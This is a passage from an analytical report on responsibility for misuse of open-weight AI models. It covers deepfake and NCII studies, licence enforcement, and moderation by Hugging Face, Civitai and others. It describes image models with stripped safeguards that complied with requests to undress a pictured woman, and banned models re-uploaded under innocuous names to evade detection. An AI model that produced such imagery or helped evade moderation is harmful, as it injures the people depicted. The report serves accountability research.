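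The argument is much weaker for specialised models. A model fine-tuned to produce sexual images of one named actress has few innocent uses, and its creator knows what people will do with it without having to supervise them. GPT-4chan is in between, since researchers had a use for it but it was most distinctive for producing abusive text.

Even when the user is to blame, others can have a duty to prevent the harm. A chemist who sells poison to an obviously murderous customer still deserves criticism, even though the customer did the poisoning. Creators can also make misuse harder, even if they can't stop it completely. And users of downloaded models are often impossible to identify, so holding only users responsible would often leave no one accountable.

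Developers have for years been attracted to the argument that technology is a neutral tool and its users are responsible for what they do with it. *Ethically Aligned Design of Autonomous Systems* (2019) reported that developers assigned the main responsibility to users, regardless of how responsibly the developers themselves behaved. Ruster's *Responsible AI Practices* lists the perceived neutrality of technology among four common barriers to responsible work in organisations.

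### How developers pass responsibility along the chain

Developers hand responsibility to others in the AI supply chain as well as to users. Widder and Nafus (2022), in *Dislocated Accountabilities in the AI Supply Chain*, interviewed 27 people who build AI systems at companies, at universities and on open-source projects. Most acknowledged that AI could do harm, but they generally thought that preventing it was someone else's job, usually someone elsewhere in the chain.

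People who made general components placed responsibility on those who used them. One compared his work to making equipment that produces pipe, which a customer then uses for gun barrels, and said, "I don't know how I stop [harm], because I didn't make the gun." This goes further than the knife comparison, because the speaker denies making the tool at all.

An engineer in the middle of the chain had built a machine translation demonstration from existing parts. He did not take full responsibility for the framework he had used, because others had written it, and he thought that "the final responsibility lies at the client's side". He expected the next engineer to know about bias in translations. Further down the chain, a technical lead worked at a company that built virtual reality software for defence clients. His colleagues dealt with these direct customers, which let him "turn a blind eye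 to certain social aspects".

Widder and Nafus trace the pattern to modularity, the practice of building software from separate parts so that nobody has to understand the whole. Modularity makes large projects possible, but it encourages people to see the consequences of their part as outside their work. Some companies reinforced this view. One participant had no working time set aside for ethical questions, and others said their teams gave the ethics paperwork to contractors.

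The interviews cannot show how common these attitudes are, because the researchers spoke to only 27 people and found some of them through existing contacts. The interviewees were also discussing ordinary commercial and academic work, not models trained on toxic data. But the same reasoning appears when such models are released. A creator can say that the data was already public, a host that it only stores files, and a distributor that it only runs what others have made.

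This has become a standard explanation in later work. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026) repeats that modularity can diffuse responsibility, and *No One to Blame* (2026) concludes that when several roles or teams in an organisation share responsibility, it can become impossible to identify anyone who must answer for a bad outcome. This seems too pessimistic for model releases, because somebody decided to upload the file, somebody runs the site that accepted it, and both decisions usually leave a public record.

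Developers may also overestimate how separate their parts of the supply chain are. Hopkins, Struckman and colleagues argue in *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* that AI supply chains lack the modularity of conventional ones. A car maker can replace a faulty brake with one from another supplier, but a creator who fine-tunes a model has no equivalent way to remove what the base model learned from its training data.

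Several people Widder and Nafus interviewed used what influence they had. One team removed parts of its software that would have made it easy to turn a face detector, which finds faces in a picture, into a system that identifies the people. A determined customer could still build one, but it would take more work. Another team gave low priority to a project for tracking garment workers' movements until the client lost interest.

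Widder and Nafus propose three ways to change the pattern. Developers could keep the division of labour but pass along documentation, with each party adding what it knows. Companies could strengthen the links between them by writing duties into contracts and, as customers, asking suppliers awkward questions. Or developers could stop building general parts for unknown users and work closely with the people a system will affect. This third approach would suit a harassment filter built with forum moderators, but is hard to combine with publishing weights for anyone to use.

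### Stable Diffusion's release

*Video Deepfake Abuse* (Kamachee, Casper et al., 2025) makes the most detailed recent case for holding developers and hosts responsible for what users do. It begins with two image generators from 2022.

OpenAI announced DALL-E 2 in April 2022 and kept it on its own servers. The company said it filtered explicit images out of the training data, blocked explicit requests and celebrities' names, and suspended suspicious accounts. Researchers later found ways around some of these safeguards, but Kamachee and colleagues know of no large-scale use of DALL-E 2 to make intimate images of particular people.

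Stability AI published the weights of Stable Diffusion 1.0 that August. It had taken precautions too: a licence, a user agreement, a beta test and a filter that blocked sexual pictures. Anyone who downloaded the model could switch off the filter by editing the code, and the company did not report testing whether people could use the model to make non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII). The training images, from LAION-5B, included a good deal of pornography.

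At first, misuse mostly targeted celebrities. In September, other developers released DreamBooth, a technique for teaching an image model what a particular person looks like from three to five photographs. Private individuals could then be targeted using a few pictures from social media. Hobbyists fine-tuned versions for sexual content and built simple interfaces, and others turned these into "nudifying" apps that need no technical skill. One analysis found that 34 providers of synthetic NCII had more than 24 million visitors in September 2023.

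Many people caused this harm, and Stability AI did not make DreamBooth or the apps. Its share of the responsibility depends on what it could have foreseen and controlled. People had been making sexual deepfakes with AI since about 2017, so the general risk was clear, although it was harder to predict how quickly it would spread to private individuals. The company could also have filtered its training data, as it did three months later.

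Stability AI released Stable Diffusion 2.0 in November 2022, after using an automatic filter to remove adult images from the training data. Users complained that it was useless for sexual content and poor at celebrities and artists' styles. The company seems to have resumed including sexual images in the training data for its next major version, SDXL, released in July 2023, though it did not say so. Kamachee and colleagues searched Civitai for variants and pictures made with each generation.

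| Generation | Adult images in training data | Variants tagged as sexual | Sexual variants per 100 others | Hits for three sexual search terms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.x | Included | 37,075 | 49 | More than 179,345 |
| Stable Diffusion 2.x | Filtered | 186 | 20 | 128 |
| SDXL | Not disclosed | 19,015 | 69 | 300,000 or more |

Much of the fall from 37,075 sexual variants to 186 reflects version 2's general unpopularity, so not all of it can be attributed to filtering. The ratios imply that Civitai also had only about 930 non-sexual variants of version 2, compared with roughly 76,000 of version 1. The ratio of sexual to non-sexual variants still fell by more than half, which is a large effect, and some users had abandoned version 2 because of the filter. Kamachee and colleagues accept that changes in design or in the community's preferences may also have contributed.

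The episode also shows why a developer might choose not to filter. Stability AI's filtering seems to have worked, but its users punished the company for it.

### A few video models behind most sexual variants

Kamachee and colleagues argue that this history is now repeating with open-weight video models. They identified ten families of these models downloaded from Hugging Face more than 10,000 times in a month. They then searched for each family on six Reddit forums, Civitai and a site that archives Civitai's models, and separated sexual results from the rest.

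The table lists the four families whose use the researchers considered disproportionately sexual. The first figure is the family's share of all sexual results, and the figure in brackets is its share of the other results.

| Model family | Reddit posts | Variants on Civitai and the archive | Videos on Civitai |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wan 2.x (Alibaba) | 40% (16%) | 62% (41%) | 94% (91%) |
| Stable Video Diffusion (Stability AI) | 46% (24%) | 8% (9%) | Not available |
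| HunyuanVideo (Tencent) | 6% (9%) | 16% (24%) | 5% (3%) |
| LTX-Video (Lightricks) | 0.5% (11%) | 6% (3%) | 1% (6%) |

Two model families accounted for about 86% of the sexual results on Reddit, and Alibaba's Wan alone accounted for 62% of the sexual variants. This supports the claim that a few developers' decisions affect most of the activity. A precaution taken by Alibaba would therefore reach far more people than the same precaution taken by a developer whose model few people use.

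The researchers also looked for precautions in the ten developers' technical reports and licences. Alibaba devoted one sentence to filtering sexual content from Wan's training data. The developers of CogVideoX said by email that they had filtered their data and tested the model, but gave no details. Nvidia reported testing its Cosmos model for sexual content. None of the ten mentioned safeguards in the weights, a staged release or tests after harmful fine-tuning. Five had a licence clause against NCII, which was the most common precaution.

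Kamachee and colleagues conclude that developers who train realistic video models without effectively filtering out sexual content, and then publish the weights without sufficient safeguards, "foreseeably contribute" to harm they could have reduced. They also conclude that hosts amplify that harm if they do not actively look for and remove models designed for NCII.

### What search counts can prove

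Neither conclusion follows from the counts alone. A search result does not show that someone used the model, and a search for "Wan" or "mochi" can return posts about something else. Sexual content may also show consenting adults or invented people, so it is not necessarily NCII. The researchers used it as a proxy for NCII because searching for actual abuse raises ethical and legal problems. They acknowledge the difference, but the proxy could mislead if a model were popular for legal pornography and rarely used against real people.

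A model's share of sexual content can also reflect its popularity. Wan was used to make 94% of the sexual videos that the researchers counted on Civitai, but also 91% of the others, so its high share in that comparison mostly reflects how widely it was used. Wan was the only model family whose share of sexual results was larger than its share of other results in every comparison. For the other three families, this was true in only one comparison each, which is thin evidence that they were used disproportionately for sexual content.

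The reasoning about Alibaba also risks being circular. The company said it had filtered Wan's training data, but Kamachee and colleagues infer from the model's popularity for sexual content that the filter was not a strong safeguard. People may have added the ability to make such content by fine-tuning, as they can with any open-weight model, or may have preferred Wan because it makes better videos. Testing the original model would give clearer evidence of how well the filter worked.

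The conclusions are still reasonable, because they depend more on foresight and available precautions than on the counts. By 2025 developers had three years of evidence about how people use unfiltered image models, which Stability AI did not have in August 2022. They also had an example of filtering that had probably reduced sexual use. A developer who publishes a similar model without precautions could therefore have foreseen the result.

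The conclusions concern causation, foresight and the duty to prevent harm. They do not show that Alibaba intended abuse or that a court would hold it liable. An Arkansas law of April 2025 lets the state's attorney general sue the developer or provider of an image generator used to make deepfakes if it lacked "reasonable safeguards". In such a case, a court would have to decide what safeguards are reasonable for a model whose weights anyone can alter.

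Keeping a model's weights private does not by itself prevent misuse. xAI runs its Grok image tool on its own servers, and in January 2026 people used it to make as many as 7,751 sexualised images in an hour. A company that hosts its own model has less excuse than the publisher of an open-weight model, because it can see requests and refuse them.

### How licences are supposed to pass duties on

Half of the video developers relied at least partly on licences to prevent NCII. Licences are the usual way for creators to try to keep some influence over how strangers use their models. *Behavioral Use Licensing for Responsible AI* (2020) argued that developers should add behavioural-use clauses, which forbid particular uses of a model, so that they could share their work without approving everything people did with it. It conceded that these clauses would be hard to enforce.

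The scheme is meant to work like this:

1. The developer publishes a model with a licence that lists forbidden uses, such as harassment or unsupervised medical advice.
2. Someone downloads the model and thereby accepts the terms.
3. If that person fine-tunes the model and publishes the result, the licence requires the new version to carry the same restrictions.
4. People who download the new version accept them in turn.
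5. If anyone breaks the terms, the developer can withdraw permission and go to court.

According to *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025), Google's licence for its Gemma models, for example, requires anyone who passes on Gemma or a model derived from it to include a copy of the agreement. The agreement restricts certain uses, including sexually explicit ones. If everyone complied, even users of a model five derivations removed from Gemma would receive Google's restrictions.

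Developers adopted such licences quickly. The best-known family is the Responsible AI Licences (RAIL). *Moderating Model Marketplaces* (2023) found the open version, OpenRAIL, on 0.54% of the model pages on Hugging Face in late September 2022, a month after Stable Diffusion was released under an OpenRAIL licence. By January 2024, RAIL licences were the second most common type among models with a licence, according to *On the Standardization of Behavioral Use Clauses and Their Adoption* (2024), which attributes their popularity among image generators to Stable Diffusion. *New Tools are Needed for Tracking Adherence to AI Model Behavioral Use* (2025) put their share at 12.1% of models, compared with 61.5% for ordinary open-source licences, which do not restrict use.

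### Restrictions that disappear on the way

The duty to pass the licence terms on is the weakest part of this arrangement. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* traced family trees among roughly two million models on Hugging Face and found that licences tended to shift from commercial terms towards permissive and other open-source ones as people built new models from old ones.

Applications drop the restrictions even more often. Jewitt, Li and colleagues (2025), in *From Hugging Face to GitHub*, looked for popular Hugging Face models in the code of about 136,000 software projects on GitHub. They checked that each program ran the model and did not just mention it, then compared the two licences. The licences conflicted in 35.5% of 362,424 links between a model and a project. In 84.9% of these conflicts, the model had AI-specific restrictions and the project's licence let people do almost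 anything. Only 0.4% of the links from restricted models led to a project that kept the same kind of licence.

These figures measure licence paperwork, and they depend heavily on what counts as a conflict. When the researchers applied the European Commission's older licence tool to the same links, the rate was only 3.2%. They argue that this tool misses conflicts because it was not designed for restrictions on use. They are probably right, but their own rule may be too strict in some cases. Many programs contain only an instruction to fetch a model from Hugging Face, and writing that instruction is arguably not distributing the model.

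A missing licence also does not mean that anyone misused the model. Jewitt and colleagues suspect convenience, ignorance and habit more than bad faith, and their software could suggest a suitable licence for 86.4% of the conflicts. These suggestions would help honest programmers tell their users about the restrictions, but a harasser would ignore even a correctly worded licence.

### Whether a court would enforce the terms

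A developer that finds a violation of its terms of use may still have no legal case. Henderson and Lemley (2024) examined such terms under American law in *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* and concluded that most would be difficult to enforce.

A licence normally gets its force from copyright. The owner permits copying on certain conditions, and anyone who breaks them is copying illegally. But copyright protects human expression, and a model's weights come from an automatic process. The weights are also arguably functional, like a method or procedure, which copyright does not cover. If nobody owns a copyright in the weights, there may be nothing to license.

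The developer could instead claim that the user broke a contract, but a contract binds only people who agreed to it. Someone who downloads Llama from Meta's official page must click to accept the terms, but someone who gets a copy elsewhere may never see them. Henderson and Lemley note that people regularly re-upload models with the terms altered or missing. Some American courts also refuse to enforce contracts that give a party control over copying that copyright law doesn't give it. In 2022 an appeals court rejected such a claim by Genius, a lyrics website that had sued Google for copying its transcriptions. Other courts are more willing to enforce these contracts, so the outcome may depend on where the developer sues.

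As of December 2024, Henderson and Lemley knew of no developer that had sued to enforce its responsible-use terms. They considered people who make non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII) obvious targets, since the terms of nearly all open image generators would forbid it. Meta eventually stopped sending takedown notices for the leaked LLaMA weights, partly because people contested the notices. Public authorities have been more willing to sue. In August 2024, San Francisco's city attorney sued the operators of websites that used altered open models to make NCII. The city sued under a state law, so its case did not depend on a developer's licence.

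Henderson and Lemley only partly regret that these terms are weak, because companies have also used them to hinder competitors and intimidate researchers who look for flaws. They would prefer legislatures to decide which uses of AI are wrong, and they advise developers to rely more on technical safeguards.

Licences have some uses outside court. Honest users can learn from them what the creator considers misuse, and companies with lawyers may take notice. They can also give a host a reason to act. According to *Moderating Model Marketplaces*, Hugging Face staff cited a section of the underlying project's licence when explaining a decision to take down a model relating to China's leader, Xi Jinping. The restriction worked because Hugging Face chose to apply it.

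Often nobody enforces even the simplest licence terms. Henderson and Lemley report that Meta's licence for Llama 3.1 requires the name of any model built on it to begin with "Llama". Featherless' *SicariusSicariiStuff/Assistant_Pepe_70B* (2026) lists a model under that licence, but the model's name does not begin with "Llama". Anyone can see this without running the model, but checking whether a customer has used it to harass someone would require access to private conversations.

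### A model "bad on purpose"

Featherless also sells access to a model that shows how a warning can weaken as a model passes between creator, host and distributor. Featherless' *davidafrica/qwen2.5-fourchan_s1098_lr1em05_r32_a64_e1* (2026) describes a language model that its creator, davidafrica, fine-tuned from Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. The listing, dated 26 February 2026, warns that this is a research model trained "bad on purpose" and unsuitable for real products and services.

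The model's name gives more information than the description. "Fourchan" indicates text from or in the style of 4chan, and the letters and numbers after it look like experiment settings. Davidafrica made several versions differing only in the number after the "s", which suggests a researcher repeating the same training run to check the result. Another series is called "incel_slang", after an online subculture known for misogyny. Making such models can be reasonable research, as Liang and Reich accepted even while condemning Kilcher's bots.

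The name has the form that Hugging Face uses, with the user first and then the model, so the creator presumably published it there. Featherless then wrote, or had software write, a description for its own customers. The first listing mentions a "potentially problematic dataset" but not 4chan, hate speech or harassment. The wording changes from one version to the next:

- The s89 listing (2026) says that the creator trained the model with intentional biases.
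- The s67 listing (2026) says that the creator deliberately trained it poorly for research.
- The s3 listing (2026) says that the creator trained it "to perform poorly".

A customer who read in the last description that the model performs poorly might expect wrong answers and get abuse instead. This could happen even if every licence term worked as intended, because the warning that reached the customer no longer mentioned abuse.

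Featherless lists the s67 version at $0.40 for input and $0.80 for output. If these prices are per million tokens, as is usual, 80 cents would buy about 15,000 posts of 50 words each, half as many as Kilcher's bots wrote. There is no evidence that anyone has used the models this way. The listings give no test results, so there is also no evidence that the models are as abusive as their name suggests. Featherless marks the version as "cold", which probably means no server was running it, so the company may have earned almost nothing from it.

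| Party | What it knew | What it could stop | What it gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba (base-model developer) | That people would fine-tune Qwen, but not how | Nothing after publishing the weights | Wider use of its models |
| davidafrica (creator) | What data it used and why | The upload, or open access to it | Research results |
| Hugging Face (host) | The name and any warning on the page, if anyone looked | Downloads from its own site | Another model in its collection |
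| Featherless (distributor) | The name and the warning, which it repeats | Every request, at any time | Payment for use |
| The customer (user) | What the request was for | Their own requests | The text |

Alibaba has the weakest connection to any harm, since it made a general model and could not have foreseen this version. Davidafrica knew the most about this version and gave an honest warning, but could have offered the weights only to researchers who asked for them. Whether publishing them openly was careless depends on how abusive the model is, which Davidafrica was best placed to measure.

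Featherless has the clearest duty to act on anything customers do through its service. It repeats the warning, charges for access and runs the model on its own machines. Unlike the creator, it can still refuse a request, close an account or withdraw the model. It could also restrict the model to customers who describe a research purpose, or at least state plainly what the training data was. But in its listing for Assistant_Pepe_70B, Featherless recommends that model to people who want "unfiltered interactions", at $2.88 for both input and output.

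Hugging Face's responsibility for a model depends on what it knows about it. It cannot read every page closely, and a name alone does not prove that a model is dangerous. Once it receives a specific complaint, however, it can no longer plead ignorance. In July 2025 Transformer sent the company links to models designed to make sexual images of real people, which its own rules prohibited. Hugging Face removed some but not all of them. Its executives had written the year before that responsibility for deepfake pornography "lies with society as a whole". Society may well share the blame, but Hugging Face could have deleted the remaining models.

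## How hosting platforms moderate models in practice

The models that Transformer reported in 2025 should have been easy for Hugging Face to deal with. Most moderation is harder because usually nobody has complained, and the host has to work out a file's purpose from a page its uploader wrote.

### Content and tool at once

A moderator can read a whole post before deciding whether to remove it, but has much less information when judging a model. *Moderating Model Marketplaces*, by Robert Gorwa and Michael Veale, explains why. Models contain content, because they can memorise parts of their training data and reproduce them later. They are also tools that other people can use in ways the creator never considered.

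If the Bramble group uploaded its weights, a moderator would face both problems. Bramble might have memorised the home address of someone the forum's users once harassed, and the moderator could find out only by prompting it repeatedly. Prompting would not show whether the people downloading the model were using it to build filters or to threaten councillors.

Moderation mistakes can also do more damage with models than with posts. A post distresses the people who see it, but as Gorwa and Veale point out, someone can connect a model to an automated system that spreads its output across the internet.

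The volume of uploads also limits manual review. Huang (2026) reported in *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face* that people were sharing more than 3 million models on Hugging Face by September 2026. Spending five minutes reviewing each would take 250,000 hours, or about 140 years for one full-time employee. Hosts therefore depend heavily on what creators write about their models and what users report.

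### Hugging Face's rules and measures

Hugging Face had no content policy when Kilcher uploaded GPT-4chan in 2022. It later wrote one centered on consent, which, according to Hugging Face's *Announcing our new Community Policy*, applies both to what users see and to how content represents people's identities. The company prefers to settle disputes by getting users and creators to cooperate.

By July 2026, Hugging Face's rules prohibited sexual content made without the explicit consent of the people shown, and any sexual content involving minors. They also prohibited models designed to disrupt computer systems, break into them or write malicious code. When a model raises concerns, Hugging Face can choose among five measures.

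| Measure | What changes | What remains possible |
|---|---|---|
| Warning tag | The page carries the label "Not For All Audiences" | Anyone can download the model |
| Lower visibility | The model is harder to come across on the site | Anyone with the link can download it |
| Request to make it private | The creator hides the model from other users | The creator can refuse |
| Gate | Visitors must accept terms or win approval | Approved users can pass on copies |
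| Block | Nobody can download the model from the page | People can share copies elsewhere |

The milder measures suit a researcher who made a questionable model in good faith and wants to stay on good terms with the host, but they do little to stop an anonymous account that exists only to distribute prohibited files. Hugging Face went as far as blocking GPT-4chan, whose creator was publicly known and willing to negotiate.

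Hugging Face has been less consistent with language models whose safeguards someone has removed. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*, counted more than 6,500 models tagged as such in July 2026. Removing safeguards does not by itself break the platform's rules, which depend on what a model is designed for. In early October the company took down one of these models, whose name advertised it for cyberattacks. It left up other models by the same creator, as well as models that other people openly marketed for attacks. Hugging Face did not answer questions about the difference.

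This may be because somebody reported the first model and nobody reported the rest. That would fit the company's usual practice, but it would also mean that whether the company acts on a model depends on who happens to notice it.

### What other hosts allow

Civitai used to prohibit suggestive images of real people on its pages but allow models that could produce them, as long as the models' sample images were not suggestive. A creator could therefore publish a model of a named actress with sample images of her fully clothed, and anyone who downloaded it could use it to make suggestive ones.

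Gorwa and Veale include GitHub, a Microsoft-owned platform that mainly hosts program code, because it has the same difficulty with tools that have good and bad uses. For example, code that exploits a security flaw can help both defenders testing their systems and criminals trying to break in. In March 2021 GitHub removed a working attack on Microsoft's email software, and security researchers protested. GitHub then revised its rules to allow such code for research but let the company restrict it during widespread abuse. It also prohibits projects designed to make NCII.

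A large archive site for image models publishes no content policy. It began as a way to preserve models that Civitai and other hosts had removed, and its guide for contributors sets no limits on what they may list.

Wang, Xu and Lin (2026), in *Monet*, compared the written policies of seven hosts, including Hugging Face and Civitai. All seven prohibited or restricted deepfakes of real people, hateful or extremist content, and copyright infringement. Only five expressly covered sexual content involving minors, though the other two may rely on a general ban on illegal material.

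### Deepfake models before Civitai's ban

Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt (2025), in *Deepfakes on Demand*, measured how far practice differed from the written rules at the end of 2024. They collected every Civitai model tagged "Celebrity", which creators used for models of identifiable people. Users had downloaded these 34,439 models almost 15 million times since November 2022.

Most of these were LoRAs (low-rank adaptations), small add-on files that let an existing image model depict something new, such as a particular person's face. Some creators said they had used as few as 20 photographs, and according to one tutorial, the process could take 15 minutes on a well-equipped home computer. The targets included celebrities and at least one Instagram user with fewer than 10,000 followers.

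Hawkins and colleagues then labelled 15,349 variants of two popular image model families by hand, using their names and descriptions.

| | Hugging Face | Civitai |
|---|---|---|
| Variants checked | 5,158 | 10,191 |
| Variants made to depict real people | 197 (3.8%) | 1,884 (18.5%) |

About 96% of these deepfake variants targeted women. The researchers found no mention of the subjects' consent.

Hugging Face's lower share may not be due to its stricter rules, because the researchers sampled the two sites differently. On Civitai, they counted only LoRAs, and they set different minimum numbers of downloads for the two sites. Civitai also specialised in image models, so creators of deepfakes had more reason to go there. The researchers generated no pictures, for ethical reasons, so they could not tell how realistic or sexual the output was. Only 14.5% of the "Celebrity" models were tagged "sexy"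 and 0.2% were tagged "nude", but creators had good reason to avoid those words on a site that prohibited sexual pictures of real people.

Two findings suggest that enforcement could have worked. One account had uploaded 975 of the "Celebrity" models, so banning a few people would have removed a noticeable share. Civitai also seems to have enforced the rule it took most seriously. The team found no models on the site designed for photorealistic images of minors, and Civitai said it had blocked 400 attempts to upload models optimised for child abuse imagery.

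### Payment companies and the ban on real people

Civitai changed its policy on models of real adults when its income was at risk. Payment processors, the companies that handle card payments for websites, did not want to be associated with non-consensual pornography. Civitai tightened its content rules on 23 April 2025 and banned all models of real people in May. 404 Media's *Civitai Ban of Real People Content Deals Major Blow* reports that the company cited the processors and new rules in the United States and Europe.

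Civitai hosted models of real people for two and a half years, even though its own policy said that everyone had a right to their likeness and journalists had repeatedly shown how people used the models. It stopped only under pressure from payment companies. Those companies are not accountable to anyone for such decisions, and they could press a host just as hard over lawful material.

Laura Wagner and Eva Cetinic of the University of Zurich found that Civitai deleted at least 50,000 models of real people. The company had announced its ban on them in advance, so users had time to save copies. They organised on Discord, a chat service, and shared a program that moved models to Hugging Face in batches. 404 Media found more than 5,000 of the deleted models there in July 2025.

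The copies had names such as "LORA" or "Test model", so searching Hugging Face for an actress's name would not reveal them. The archivists had built a separate search site where people could enter a model's old name or its hash (a short code, computed from a file's contents, that identifies the file) and get a link to the copy on Hugging Face. A study that relied on names and descriptions, as Hawkins and colleagues' did, would have missed all of these models.

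About a tenth of the deleted models had reappeared on Hugging Face within two months, and others may have been uploaded to other sites. The ban made most of the 50,000 harder to find, but volunteers probably saved the popular ones first.

It is unclear whether the copies broke Hugging Face's rules. 404 Media found nothing in the policy that explicitly prohibited models of real people, but Hawkins and colleagues had quoted a clause against content published without the explicit consent of the people it represented. The wording may have changed between the two readings. Sexual models more clearly broke the rules, yet Transformer found one that had been on the site for almost five months, with sample images of an actress that resembled pictures of her as a child. It must have been uploaded before Civitai's ban, so the later influx of copies does not explain why Hugging Face missed it.

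The company replied that its team was always working to identify such content and asked people to report it. When Transformer published its update, the most prolific uploaders still had their accounts.

### A count across eight hosts

The study by Wang, Xu and Lin, which collected data up to the end of May 2026, covers the wider market for image models that creators openly advertise for harmful uses. It worked in four steps:

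1. The researchers listed everything that at least one of the seven hosts' policies prohibited or restricted.
2. They turned the list into 99 search terms and ran them on those seven hosts and the archive.
3. A language model read the descriptions of 42,906 results and picked out 28,948 models that make images from text.
4. The language model then marked 23,947 of these as advertised for at least one harmful use.

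Two experts checked a sample of 500 classifications from the last step and found the language model 90% accurate.

| Advertised use | Share of the 23,947 |
|---|---|
| Sexual content of any kind | 75.74% |
| Copying protected characters or styles | 37.85% |
| Minors in sexual contexts | 4.6% |
| Likenesses of real people | 3.9% |
| Violence, gore and horror | 3.91% |
| Hate, harassment and extremism | One model |

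(Many models have more than one use, so the shares overlap.)

"Harmful" is a very broad term here that includes erotic pictures of invented adults, which several of the hosts allow, and drawings of cartoon characters. The researchers also counted each version and copy of a model separately, so the number of distinct models is smaller than their total. But they could not find models whose creators concealed the purpose, like the "Test model" copies, so they regard their total as a minimum.

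The study found only one model for hate and extremism, but that should not reassure anyone about models trained on toxic text. The study left out language models such as GPT-4chan, and few people who want hateful pictures need a specialised model to make them.

Wang and colleagues tested whether 170 of the models did what their creators promised by comparing them with the 18 general models they came from. An automatic judge scored the pictures for harmfulness from 1 to 5. On requests for their advertised use, the specialised models averaged 3.42, against 3.07 for the general ones. The small gap suggests that the general models could already produce a good deal of harmful material. But the test used generic requests, so it is weak evidence about deepfake models, which mainly add one particular person's face.

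### Mirrors and models that outlive a ban

According to Wang and colleagues, hosts had copied 40.76% of the 23,947 models from other hosts. All 8,318 of the archive's entries count as copies, and they make up 85% of all the copied models. On the other seven hosts together, only about 9% of the models carried a label saying the host had copied them.

The archive also provides the study's main evidence about bans. Of its 8,318 entries, 997 (11.99%) were for models that Civitai no longer offered but people could still get through the archive. The study calls these models banned, though creators may have withdrawn some of them. The 997 are only about 4% of all 23,947. The 11.99% figure also doesn't measure how often bans fail, because it leaves out banned models that nobody archived.

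April 2025 was the busiest month for copying in the dataset, and almost half of that month's models appeared on the archive on 24 April, the day after Civitai tightened its rules. The number of new harmful models on Civitai itself hardly changed, falling from 451 in April to 446 in May.

The archive stores few files itself. It lists models and links to copies on other sites, and its upload guide recommends Hugging Face for storage. Wang and colleagues traced 3,820 of its files to 942 Hugging Face repositories (project folders), which belonged to 424 accounts. About 80% of the folders had no description or an empty one, and fewer than 12% carried the "Not For All Audiences" tag. Users can't tell what is in a folder with a blank page, so few of them complain about it.

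So few accounts are involved that Hugging Face could disable much of this storage without reviewing millions of models, starting with the archive's public links. The researchers also recommend that hosts share the hashes of models they have removed, so that other hosts can recognise the same files under new names. This would have caught exact copies of Civitai's deleted models. Even a slight change to a file would give it a new hash, but most uploaders had no reason to make one because nobody was checking for copies.

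Sales sustain some of the supply. The study linked 668 models on three hosts to a single business that listed prices for 649 characters and styles and recorded 914 completed orders. Two companies also offered 3,930 of the models through APIs, so customers did not have to download anything. Those companies can see and refuse requests, and payment processors could put the same pressure on them as on Civitai.

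### The audit of Hugging Face's Spaces

Hugging Face also runs models for visitors through "Spaces", small apps that people can use in a web browser, often for free. The European non-profit AI Forensics audited Spaces in the summer of 2026, and *Unmoderated by Design* (Bouchaud and Semenzin, 2026) describes three tests.

In the first test, the researchers looked for safeguards. They collected popular Spaces for 14 kinds of task and had a language model read the source code of the nearly 500 that produced images or video. Only 3% contained code to check the output for explicit content, and none checked the user's request or uploaded picture. The test covered only the code written by each Space's creator, so it would have missed safeguards built into the underlying model.

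For the second test, the researchers gave the models behind nine leading image-editing Spaces a picture of a clothed woman, generated with AI to avoid harming a real person. They asked each model in plain words to make the woman topless, and seven complied. One picture and one request are enough to show that those seven had no effective safeguard, but nine models are too few to estimate a rate for the whole site. WIRED reported that most of the Spaces were described as general image editors and none was presented as a tool for undressing people.

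The third test measured what people asked image-editing Spaces to do. The researchers set up their own, which recorded each request and returned an error message instead of a picture. In a week, they received 1,081 different requests in 33 languages and used a language model to sort them.

| Finding | Share | Approximate number of requests |
|---|---|---|
| Sexual requests | 73% of all requests | 790 |
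| Requests to undress or sexualise the person pictured | 83% of sexual requests | 655 |
| Requests targeting a minor | 6.7% of sexual requests | 53 |

Women were the targets of 95% of the requests to undress or sexualise someone. Recognisable people appeared in 3.6% of requests, so most of the targets, if they were real, were private individuals. The researchers could not tell how many of the uploaded pictures showed real people.

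Bouchaud and Semenzin consider 73% a minimum because they had not advertised their Spaces for sexual use. This is doubtful, since a new and unknown tool may attract people whom other tools have refused, and users who got an error message may have reworded their request and tried again. The researchers recorded no accounts or addresses, so they could not tell how many requests came from the same person. Even if the true share were half as large, such use would be far too common for a host to treat as a rare accident.

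Like Kilcher's bots, the third test involved people who did not know they were part of an experiment. But the researchers generated nothing, kept no identifying details and told Hugging Face about their findings before publishing them.

### What changed after the audit

AI Forensics published the audit on 28 July 2026. Within days, Sarah El Haïry, France's High Commissioner for Childhood, referred the matter to the European Commission, the French media regulator Arcom, and Pharos, the police service for reporting illegal online content, according to Loupia's *Hugging Face confronté au problème des modèles IA* (2026).

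On 30 July Senator Margaret Wood Hassan, the ranking member of the US Congress's Joint Economic Committee, wrote to Clément Delangue of Hugging Face (Joint Economic Committee (2026)). She asked how Hugging Face reviewed Spaces before they went public, how many it had found that could make non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII), how many it had removed, and how a victim could notify the company. She wanted answers by 20 August.

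According to the letter, Hugging Face reportedly acknowledged a "gap" in the safeguards that some developers of image-editing tools had adopted and said it was working on the problem. The company also reportedly said that filtering requests or scanning output across the whole platform was not technically possible. Paul Bouchaud, who led the audit, told WIRED that the company could easily filter a system's inputs and outputs.

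Spaces run whatever code their creators write, so no single filter would correctly interpret every request and every kind of output. But a host can find out what an app can do without reading every request. On 5 August, AI Forensics updated the web page for its audit, *Unmoderated by Design* (2026), to describe a prototype that automatically tests whether a Space can produce NCII. When run on Hugging Face, the prototype had found Spaces that could. Hugging Face could use such a test to decide which Spaces need a filter before they go public. A dishonest creator might change the app after it passes, so the company would have to repeat the test without warning.

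Few changes have been visible since then. Some pages promoting undressing services disappeared after WIRED contacted Hugging Face, though the magazine could not tell whether its questions were the reason. By early December 2026, the company had apparently not published a reply to Hassan or announced a new rule or platform-wide safeguard. It may have replied privately or made changes that outsiders cannot see.

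On 3 September the chipmaker Nvidia, which has far more money for moderation, agreed to buy the company for about $12.9 billion. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, promised that the site would remain an open platform and support models "from every model builder". A host can keep that promise and still remove models that break its rules, but the announcement emphasizes openness.

### The case against heavier moderation

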